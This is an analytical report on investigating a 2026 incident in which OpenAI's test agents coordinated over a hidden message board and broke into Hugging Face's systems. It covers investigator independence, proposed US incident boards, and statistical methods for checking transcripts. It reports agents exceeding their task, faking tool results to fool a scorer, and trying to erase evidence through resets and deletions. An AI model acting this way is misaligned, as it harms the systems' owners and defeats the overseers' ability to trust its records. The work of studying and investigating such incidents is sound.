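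The Cruise report shows that a paid investigator can publish damaging facts. It is weak evidence about paid investigations in general, because clients can usually keep reports they dislike confidential, and the public sees only those that companies chose, or felt obliged, to release.

### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was not a paid inquiry of this kind, and it did not have a public board's powers. Wijk and colleagues published the main terms with their findings, so readers can check each of the four parts of independence separately.

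METR took no fee, in line with its standing policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, which the investigators needed to run the AI agents that read the transcripts. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. The credits could not pay salaries, so they were a weaker inducement than a fee, but they still left the investigation dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could use the model, and raised the limit from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. It had to lift safety filters that had initially interfered with the analysis.

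**Questions.** METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
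7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions closely match ones that METR had proposed publicly the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a reasonable question with an informative answer, since an estimated 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, but it directed attention to the test as a cause. The agreement left out METR's proposed question about how such behaviour arises in training, which would have directed attention to OpenAI's own methods. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

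OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. It chose 26 June as the start because, it said, a model first gained administrator access to its package service that day. The investigators had no mandate to check this claim. It chose 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then, which the transcripts and Hugging Face's account support. These dates excluded the improvised message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

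The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and depended on the company for every dataset. The original plan was a single two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. For that visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked how it had built the set, and OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August. They then pointed out gaps, and on 15–16 August OpenAI gave them a further, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

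The extra visits changed the results. At first the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised hundreds of others. Under the original plan, the published report might have misdescribed the agents' chain of command. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the later visits, but it could have refused.

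OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publicly describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and labeled the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, along with some figures, and said it did so to protect intellectual property.

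According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Such a statement makes it harder for a company to remove an awkward finding without readers knowing. However, it relies on the investigators to judge what is important, and it does not cover changes of tone. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

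### The dispute over METR's independence

Some commenters on the report said it was not independent in any sense. They argued that no other industry would call an investigation independent if the company could redact the text and decide whether to invite the same investigators back. One feared that OpenAI would gain a reputation for accepting outside scrutiny without actually being scrutinized. Most of this criticism was aimed at OpenAI, and the same commenter praised the investigators for doing what they could. The proposed remedy was a law requiring companies to submit to a neutral investigation of any incident above a set level of severity.

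Other readers replied that OpenAI had widened access twice when the investigators found it inadequate, and that even a limited outside report was much better than the company's account alone. One suggested the restrictions might protect research secrets about the unreleased model, a less damaging motive than hiding the facts of the attack. That would explain the redactions about training, but it explains less well why the agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

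Wijk and colleagues had conceded part of the criticism in advance. They explain in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This concern affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

The admission is candid, but readers cannot tell which passages the influence affected. It more likely affected emphasis and wording than the counts of agents and messages. The investigators did not defer to OpenAI on the motive for the attack, since their conclusion differed from the one it had announced in July. They also reported that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked.

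The limits on scope are therefore a more serious problem than the redactions, because even an investigator who can write freely has no findings to publish on questions outside the agreed scope. The agreement left out several of the subjects on which OpenAI had the most to lose, including its safeguards and its response, so readers have only OpenAI's account of those.

Whether METR should have accepted such terms depends on what would have happened if it had refused. METR's work was a clear gain if OpenAI would otherwise have published only its own report, but the gain is less certain if a refusal would have increased pressure for a compulsory investigation. In July 2026 no US body had an established role in investigating AI incidents, so the first outcome is more plausible here. The commenters' concern about reputation applies more strongly to later cases, because companies could cite voluntary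 reports as a reason not to create such a body.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic hired METR in September 2026 to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Straits Times reported that METR would receive broad access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with the investigators. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could agree to extend it.

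These terms are wider than OpenAI's. METR can use transcripts from other periods to check whether the known incidents belong to a pattern, which its agreement with OpenAI excluded. It also has eight weeks, which leaves time to request missing data and read more transcripts by hand. But Anthropic chose its investigator and can decline an extension, which requires mutual consent. No findings appear to be public yet.

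Anthropic's announcement, as reported, leaves open who controls the final text. Such terms varied between METR's separate reviews of Anthropic's risk report. For the review published in October, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

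The difference between the two sets of terms matters even though Anthropic did not use its veto in October. If a company vetoes a report, the public may never learn that the report existed. A right to disclose redactions at least lets readers know where to be cautious.

### How the US transport board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, along with serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. In written testimony to a US Senate committee, Herr (2024) traced the first civil aviation version of the board to the 1920s and the current one to the 1970s, with significant disputes in between over its membership, size and independence. The NTSB at first depended on the Department of Transportation for money and administration, even though agencies in that department write and enforce safety rules. Congress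 separated the two in 1974.

Five members lead the NTSB. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Congress provides the budget. Investigators may enter an accident site, examine and test wreckage, copy records, and issue subpoenas that a federal court can enforce. The members vote on the final report and its statement of probable cause. The NTSB can make recommendations, but it cannot fine a company or order a repair. The law keeps its findings separate from lawsuits over blame.

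The NTSB also relies on the companies whose products or staff were involved. Under its "party system", an aircraft manufacturer, an engine maker, an airline and a pilots' union may send technical specialists to work in groups led by NTSB investigators. The NTSB does not admit lawyers, insurers or people with claims. Each party must share what it finds and may not release information about the investigation without permission. Parties can propose findings but do not take part in the NTSB's analysis or help draft its report.

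The NTSB can punish a party that breaks the rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published information about the crash. Tesla said it had withdrawn. In June 2024 the NTSB found that Boeing had given reporters non-public details about the loss of a door panel from a 737 MAX 9 in flight. It kept Boeing as a party but cut off its access to the information investigators were gathering. Both investigations continued because the NTSB did not need the companies' consent.

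In *Safety in the Skies* (1999), Lebow and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warned that the NTSB's party system creates a conflict of interest when a party may also be a defendant in lawsuits over the same accident. The party's specialists know the product best, but their employer may face large claims if the product was at fault. Lebow and colleagues recommended that the NTSB make more use of outside experts with no stake in the result.

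An AI board would face the same problem, perhaps more severely, since few people outside a developer understand its internal systems. METR's investigators relied on OpenAI researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data. Under NTSB rules those researchers could have given the same help, but OpenAI could not have set the dates, excluded questions or edited the draft. The NTSB's handling of physical evidence would be harder to copy, because its staff can take a flight recorder to their own laboratory, while an AI board would need secure facilities for running a large model, or supervised access to the developer's.

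### Proposals for a US board

In 2022 the United States tried to copy the NTSB for computer security by setting up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together experts from government agencies and private companies. Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that President Trump dismissed its members in January 2025. The board rested on an executive order, so its members did not have terms fixed by an act of Congress, as NTSB members do.

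On 18 November 2026 Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House of Representatives. It would create a replacement, the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board, inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend computer networks. The board would investigate significant cyber incidents, identify root causes and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. The bill also includes rules on membership, conflicts of interest, access to information and protecting sensitive material.

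The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation and would have to publish its criteria for choosing incidents. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* lists attacks linked to AI among the incidents the board could examine. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify, but a false tip from an AI model to the police probably would not, because it involves no intrusion.

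If the board sat inside CISA, it would sometimes have to judge CISA's own work, because CISA advises organisations on security and helps them respond to attacks. Congress removed a difficulty of this kind from transport investigations in 1974. A Senate bill from the Democrat Edward Markey would instead set up an independent five-member board with subpoena authority and a duty to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Markey's board would also examine failures of regulatory oversight and incident response, and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses so that it could study problems before they caused harm.

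Neither proposal is law. The ROOT CAUSE Act has bipartisan support (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*), but it was introduced late in the congressional term. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it.

At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules from January. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that lawmakers were preparing bills to give government and outside experts more access to advanced models. Morgan Plummer of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation told the committee that independent evaluators need enough access to verify that safeguards work.

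Others at the hearing preferred to rely on existing law. Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked where current laws fall short and warned that a rule that takes two or three years to write may be outdated by the time it takes effect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another non-profit, suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could investigate AI products for deceptive practices. He also argued that the incidents trace back to human decisions, because people designed the test environments, issued the login details and supervised the runs. That argument can support a permanent board as well as stricter enforcement. OpenAI's agreement with METR largely placed decisions of this kind out of scope.

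### Duties to report incidents

A public investigator can examine only the incidents it learns about, and current reporting duties are uneven. In the EU, the code of practice for the largest general-purpose models gives developers two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of its categories involve physical or catastrophic harm, so an intrusion that only exposes data may not count. Congress has several proposals before it. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that a House bill of that name went to committee on 25 June, and Capitol Releases describes a bill that would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity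 to the Department of Commerce. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the Act's four reporting triggers require no harm, and the Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit.

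## Testing whether the records are complete and true

An investigator who can demand records still has to check their completeness and integrity. Completeness is the share of the relevant activity that the records contain, and integrity is whether they show what happened, unaltered. A set of transcripts may leave out half of the agents, or it may cover every agent but include some fake results.

METR and Redwood tested whether their records from the Hugging Face incident were complete and true, and published the numbers. Their main evidence was a copy of the agents' message board and a set of transcripts that grew over three visits to OpenAI.

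### How the set of transcripts grew

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After reassembling what they could, Wijk and colleagues counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

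In their draft of 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had built the sets or what was missing. Two days later they proposed a wider collection of data, but were also willing to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose the second option because gathering everything would have taken much longer.

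On the second visit, the investigators had more time with the same transcripts. They decoded files, estimated when actions took place and began to match messages with the agents that had written and read them. They were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. The transcripts also did not cover some important participants, such as the agent that had introduced digital signatures on the board to prove who had written a message.

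For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents began their messages with. The rule is simple enough for a reader to see that it misses agents that never touched the board.

The earlier search looked for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of particular vulnerabilities. It was good for finding intruders, but it could not show what share of the agents on the board joined the attack, because it was more likely to pick up the ones that did. Together the two searches found about 1,300 different transcripts, which implies that roughly 100 from the earlier search were not among the 1,196 from the new one.

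| Visit | Transcripts | Selection by OpenAI | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Signs of the intrusion | The investigators could describe individual agents but drew no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Signs of the intrusion | They found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Mainly a search for the board's address | They could trace nearly any message to its author, put the agents' joint projects in order, and identify falsified tool results |

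Agents signed their messages with names they had made up, and anyone could post under any name. Until the third visit, the investigators did not know whether a name always referred to the same agent. They then used the larger set to trace messages to transcripts and found that a name usually referred to one agent, with occasional cases of mistaken identity.

### Tracing messages to their authors

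The investigators measured completeness by checking one record against another:

1. They drew messages at random from the board.
2. For each message, they searched the transcripts for the tool call that had posted it.
3. They used the share of messages with a match to estimate how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered.

If the investigators had started from the transcripts and looked for the messages on the board, every message would have had a known author, and the check could not have revealed a missing agent. Wijk and colleagues point out this weakness in another database, which they built from the transcripts to study what the messages were about.

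The investigators first ran the test on the second visit, using 100 random messages and leaving out files. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators identified the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched more closely and identified the writers of six of the 15.

OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to an author in the set of 285 transcripts. It estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity, so if the investigation had ended after the second visit, its transcripts would have been missing about 70%.

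On the third visit, the investigators drew 100 new messages from the period 7 to 13 July. An AI analysis agent searched the enlarged set and found the exact tool call for 93 of them. For six more, according to the report's text, it found the likely author but not the action that had posted the message. The results table by Wijk and colleagues lists seven such partial matches, which brings its total to 101. The calculations here use six, which fits the sample of 100.

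A random sample gives only an estimate, so it needs a margin of error. The usual "exact" method produces a 95% interval, a range that would contain the true share in at least 95% of repeated samples. For *k* matches in *n* messages, the lower limit is the true share at which *k* or more matches would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit is the share at which *k* or fewer would have that probability. For 99 matches in 100, the lower limit *p* solves

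p¹⁰⁰ + 100 p⁹⁹ (1 − p) = 0.025

which gives a *p* of about 0.946, or 94.6%. The table applies the same method to each of the tests.

| Test | Matches | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 transcripts, investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% |
| 285 transcripts, OpenAI's search of the same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| 285 transcripts, OpenAI's larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
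| 1,300 transcripts, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |
| 1,300 transcripts, action or likely author found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95–100% |

Three matches in 15 gave the investigators reason to suspect that they had records of less than half of the activity, but the true share could have been from 4% to 48%. The sample of 300 narrowed that range to a width of about ten percentage points.

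When OpenAI searched the same 15 messages again more thoroughly, the result doubled. A 95% interval accounts for chance in which messages were sampled, but not for a search that fails to recognise an author or picks the wrong one.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the final test that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The estimate of 99% supports this, although the sample alone does not quite rule out a figure just under 95%. They estimated that the transcripts contain a smaller share of the activity itself, a bit over 90%, because an agent can be in the set while part of its run is missing.

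### What the tracing test cannot see

The test covers only agents that posted on the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and about 1,200 used the board. If another agent had broken into a system alone, the investigators would have had no message from it to sample, and OpenAI's search for the board's address would not have found its transcript. The earlier search for signs of the intrusion might have found the transcript, but only if the agent had left one of the signs on OpenAI's list.

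Some agents had also started another message board, about five hours before the main one, in a different part of Artifactory, the internal package service. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within Artifactory. The investigators had the same impression but did not check it carefully. Agents also passed files to each other outside Artifactory, for example through datasets on Hugging Face.

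When the investigators looked specifically for communication outside the main board, they missed one of these channels, in which agents wrote to each other in the property fields of stored files. They found it later, while looking for agents that had tried to delete messages.

The copy of the board came from a part of Artifactory that contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". The investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million, which did not look like deliberate messages. Judging by a random sample, more than 90% of these were by-products of agents' attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tasks.

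The test also gives more weight to agents that posted often. An agent with 500 messages is 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent with one, and an agent that only read the board cannot appear at all. The test did not cover files either. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they could identify with confidence, but ran or inspected far fewer.

Even a small gap in the transcripts can matter, because a few agents had much more influence than the rest. If transcripts are missing for the agents that wrote 1% of the messages, the gap covers about 630 messages, or about 3,400 at the upper end of the 95% interval. One agent found working login details for Hugging Face on 10 July and a way to read files on its servers the next morning. Without that agent's transcript, investigators could have missed both discoveries even with 99% coverage.

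OpenAI, the party under investigation, supplied the two records, so the test would not have shown a gap if someone had removed both an agent's transcript and its messages. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. The test cannot replace that assurance.

An investigator with access to the victim's records could avoid this problem by starting from them. They could draw a random sample of the events Hugging Face recorded and look for the matching tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts. That test would also cover agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

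### Activity lost from the transcripts

Most of the 1,300 transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity. One cause was container resets, which returned an agent's isolated environment to an earlier state. A reset removed recent activity from the transcript and the agent's memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board.

Two of the 100 messages in the final tracing test came from an agent that had been reset. In its chain of thought, the agent remarked on seeing messages that it had written but did not remember. From this remark, the investigators could identify the author even though the record of the posting was gone.

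They also estimated the loss without using the board, by taking the resets whose length they could work out fairly confidently and assuming that the others were similar. On that assumption, resets had erased 7.5% of the time the agents ran after discovering the board. The investigators thought this overstated the loss of actual activity, which they put at 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the investigators' reasons for the lower figure, so readers cannot check the adjustment.

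Other transcripts stop too early. In three cases in the tracing test, the message appeared between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours after the likely author's transcript ended. The latest of the three came from an automatic script, so the agent may already have finished.

These losses may not be random. Agents submitted their answers at the end of a run, so a transcript that stops early is likely to lack the submission. Wijk and colleagues did not carefully investigate how agents cheated when submitting. They think their searches undercounted this activity, partly because of the missing endings.

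Some agents also tried to cause resets in the hope of erasing evidence from their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that any attempt had succeeded by 13 July, and the agents discussed a long series of failures on the board. But a successful attempt could have erased its own record from the transcripts, so the board is better evidence on this point.

### Falsified tool results

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool results that agents deliberately falsified. The agents mistakenly believed that ExploitGym's scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, and they wanted to show it a solution that had never happened. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool this automated scorer rather than people.

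The investigators learned of the successful falsifications only on the third visit, probably not just because they had more transcripts by then. If 7% of the earlier 285 transcripts were also affected, about 20 of them contained falsified results. The investigators had searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for deception on the first visit, and all 285 for attempts to deceive people on the second. They found the first examples only after further work on one of these deception searches, and then added a search specifically for tampering with transcripts.

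For that search, an AI model read every transcript in sections and listed the passages that seemed relevant, each with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. Analysis agents followed up on the results and identified the 96 clear cases. In one of them, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", returned immediately. The agent in that transcript then noted with excitement in its chain of thought that the falsification had worked.

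This case contains three clues that an investigator can look for in other cases: an output that the command could not have produced, a response that came too quickly, and reasoning that contradicts the recorded result. Wijk and colleagues describe all the falsified results they saw as easy-to-notice tests like this one. They found no case in which an agent had used many falsified results to achieve something larger.

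The figure of 96 is probably too low. The search missed several cases that the investigators knew of from other evidence, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. The falsifications were often technically complicated and partly took place in background programs that the AI model had trouble following. Some transcripts are also incomplete, and the missing parts may include relevant activity.

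The number is much higher on a wider measure: at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. These figures cover what agents considered or attempted, so they do not show how many transcripts contain false results.

The 7% figure is a share of transcripts, not of recorded results. Most transcripts were extremely long, and the falsified results that the investigators found were a tiny part of them. The risk is greatest where an important finding depends on a single tool result. Because the agents' preparations remained visible in their transcripts, an investigator can identify when a given agent became able to falsify results and look for separate confirmation of anything important after that point.

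### Records the agents could not change

Separate confirmation is most useful when it comes from a record the agent could not write to. Agents' edits to log files inside their own environments did not affect the transcripts that the investigators received, because OpenAI recorded those transcripts by a different mechanism.

Some parts of the transcripts were more reliable than others. Tool results passed through software that some agents had learned to interfere with, while the chain of thought came directly from the model. The investigators searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. They could therefore use an agent's reasoning to detect a false tool result a few lines earlier.

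The board was the easiest record for agents to write to, and some tried to edit or delete entries. The investigators did not see any succeed, but agents had administrator permissions by the time OpenAI copied the board.

Someone could look for deletions by reversing the tracing test and checking whether each message that an agent posted, according to its transcript, is on the board. Comparing only the totals would be misleading, because the database that the investigators built from the transcripts contains about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, far more than they identified on the board. They attribute most of the excess to messages that agents tried to post but could not, for example because they were too long, and some to duplicates. The test would have to exclude both before treating a missing message as deleted.

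Investigators can also check the agents' transcripts against logs on Hugging Face's servers. An agent that falsified a result in its own transcript would not have changed those logs by doing so. The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's systems, so they could have altered the logs too. But to hide an action from someone who compared the two records, an agent would have had to alter both consistently.

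### What "none found" is worth

Several of the investigators' conclusions rest on searches that found nothing. The investigators found no agent that had successfully rewritten earlier parts of its transcript, and none that had tried to warn a human about the attack. The strength of this evidence depends on how many transcripts they searched and how often the search would have missed a real case.

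Suppose that a behaviour occurs independently in a share *p* of runs, and that a perfect detector examines *n* of them. The probability of finding no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,300 transcripts, the limit is about 0.23%, or about one run in 430. If the true rate were higher than that, a search of this size would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time.

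Real detectors miss some cases. If a detector finds only a share *s* of the real cases, the limit rises to about 3/(*sn*). For 1,300 transcripts, a detector that misses half the cases gives a limit of 0.46%.

| Transcripts searched, none found | Detector never misses | Misses half | Misses nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | No useful limit |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 95% |
| 285 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 10% |
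| 1,300 | 0.23% | 0.46% | 2.3% |

The rows for 10 and 30 transcripts match the sizes of the searches on the first visit. Even with a perfect detector, finding nothing in 10 random transcripts would have been compatible with the behaviour occurring in a quarter of all runs.

These limits describe how often the behaviour would occur in similar runs. Because the investigators searched all 1,300 runs, they could also estimate how many cases those runs contained. If a perfect detector found nothing, there were no cases. A detector that misses half of all cases would miss all of them about 6% of the time if there were four, and about 3% of the time if there were five. The investigators could therefore be fairly confident that there were no more than four.

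To use either calculation, an investigator needs to know what share of cases the detector misses. The investigator can have people closely read a random sample of transcripts and compare their results with the detector's, or plant artificial cases in copies of the transcripts. If the detector found 10 of 20 planted cases, the best estimate would be that it finds 50% of cases, with a 95% interval from 27% to 73%. If it finds only 27%, the limit for 1,300 transcripts would be about 0.85%, compared with 0.46% if it finds 50%. Planted cases have to resemble real ones, or the detector will look better than it is.

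The known failures of the tampering search don't show how often it missed real cases. The misses also may not have been random. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Such a detector would tend to miss cases in which an agent had a plausible explanation for its actions.

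The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but these were not, because agents copied techniques from each other. A behaviour could be absent from hundreds of runs and then spread to dozens within hours. A low rate between 7 and 13 July would not guarantee a low rate a week later, or in a test where agents found a working method sooner.

A search that finds nothing is most informative about behaviour an agent has no reason to hide. The search for warnings to humans flagged ten cases, of which three to six were genuine, and in each of those the agent only considered warning someone. The investigators would probably have noticed an attempt to contact someone, because it would normally have left a visible tool call. The limit of 0.23–0.46% is therefore reasonable here.

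Skilled tampering with transcripts is much harder to rule out. A falsification that leaves no trace would escape every detector that reads only the transcripts, no matter how many it reads. Wijk and colleagues argue that such tampering is unlikely because it would take far more skill than the crude tests they found. If agents had progressed that far, the researchers would expect to see some attempts of intermediate quality, and they saw none. They also saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, though they did not search for these thoroughly.

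The argument is fairly strong for the period the investigators studied, because agents usually shared their advances with each other and the investigators had most of the board's contents. It is weaker for the following days, 13 to 19 July. The investigators had no transcripts from those days, and agents gained more access to OpenAI's infrastructure, which might have given them new ways to alter older records.

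## Reconstructing what the system did

Once investigators know how far they can trust their records, they can build a timeline. They convert the records' timestamps to one clock, link each action to an agent, combine the different parties' accounts and mark the gaps. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and METR with Redwood each built a timeline of the July attack from partly different records, so readers can check the timelines against each other.

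### Putting the records on one clock

Logs from different organisations may use different time zones, and a computer's clock may be wrong. Investigators therefore convert all times to one standard, usually Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and compare the times of events that appear in two logs to check whether the clocks agree. All three accounts of the Hugging Face attack use UTC.

The agents' transcripts were harder to place because they had no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times as follows:

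1. They looked for points at which an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. These points served as anchors.
2. A script extracted the anchors and discarded any that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its approximate start and end.
3. For an action between two anchors, they assumed that every entry in between had taken equally long.
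4. For an action before the first anchor or after the last, they extended the pattern of nearby anchors if at least four of them fitted a straight line. Otherwise they used the approximate start or end time.

The third step is linear interpolation. If the anchors are entries n₁ and n₂ of the transcript, with times t₁ and t₂, the estimated time of entry n is

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (n − n₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

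Suppose entry 400 is timestamped 10:00 and entry 500 is timestamped 10:50. The formula gives 10:30 for entry 460. But if a single command just after entry 400 ran for 40 minutes and the other entries were spread evenly over the remaining ten, the true time of entry 460 was about 10:46.

To measure such errors, the investigators hid one anchor at a time and estimated its time from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These results overstate the method's accuracy because anchors tend to cluster, so the trials over-represent stretches where estimating is easy.

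The 20 exact times from OpenAI provided a separate check. Ten were for anchors, which were accurate to within seconds. The other ten were for actions between anchors, where the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. But even if a quarter of the estimates between anchors were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 6% of the time. The check also did not cover actions near the start or end of a transcript, where Wijk and colleagues expect that some estimates may be off by hours.

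Times of this quality are good enough to order events that are hours apart, but not always those that are minutes apart. For example, at least three agents appear to have falsified tool results shortly before the agent whose method spread across the message board. One explanation the investigators give for why nobody adopted the earlier methods is that the estimated times were wrong. They also found a falsification that seemed to predate the board, which they think is an error caused by a misordered transcript, a bad time estimate or an action wrongly counted as tampering.

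### Linking actions to agents

An investigator also has to record how well the evidence supports each link in a chain of events. At about 08:00 on 9 July, the agent that had founded the message board came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone had login details. The next morning another agent found some, and noted in its chain of thought that it had to report immediately to "MARB". Wijk and colleagues infer that an agent called MARB051 had given it the assignment. They added this detail after leaving OpenAI's premises, so they could not look up the assignment. A careful timeline would mark the assignment as an inference, to distinguish it from the recorded discovery.

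Some of the gaps were in the investigators' own notes. They lost track of which agent wrote one passage they quote, and their analysis had split a message in two, so they had to rejoin the halves from context. They could not go back to the transcripts to check. Investigators who may lose access to their evidence should save the transcript's name and the passage's position with every quotation.

The number of agents that took part in an attack depends on how "took part" is defined, as well as on the records. The count of about 700 includes agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems and agents that clearly tried to help the attack, such as by searching the internet for login details. Some may have joined only briefly. A count of only the agents that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers would probably be lower.

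### Identifying the responsible system

To identify the system behind an incident, investigators have to determine which organisation ran it, which particular run was involved, and which model was used. Evidence that identifies one may be useless for identifying the others.

According to its technical timeline, which Schneier quotes, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs in the rented cloud sandbox that the agents had used as a staging ground. It matched them with logs from its own servers and decoded most of the encrypted commands. In its first notice, Hugging Face said that the attacker appeared to be using software built for security research with agents. That narrowed down the tools, but many people could have used them.

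On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. OpenAI says that nothing at that point connected this activity to the attack on Hugging Face.

The connection came on 20 July from three matches:

- **Login details.** OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside hosting service, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack.
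- **A hostname.** The network name of OpenAI's internal package service had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **A shared account.** Both companies had found the same account on the outside hosting service.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights the moment when OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

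These matches differ in strength. Agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials from public pages, where anyone could have found them, so a match on those credentials would be weak evidence. The hostname is much more specific, because it belonged to a service inside OpenAI. But it helps only someone who recognises it, and it identifies an organisation rather than a model.

The models could be identified only from OpenAI's records, and even with these, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out a small contribution from models other than the two known ones. They could not have settled this from Hugging Face's logs, because a command looks the same whichever model wrote it.

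An attacker's tools don't reliably identify the model either. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found a signing key and code for forging logins that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to make themselves administrators. An investigator who relied on the tools would have attributed this break-in to the wrong model.

### Three accounts of one attack

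The three accounts rest on different evidence and cover different periods.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
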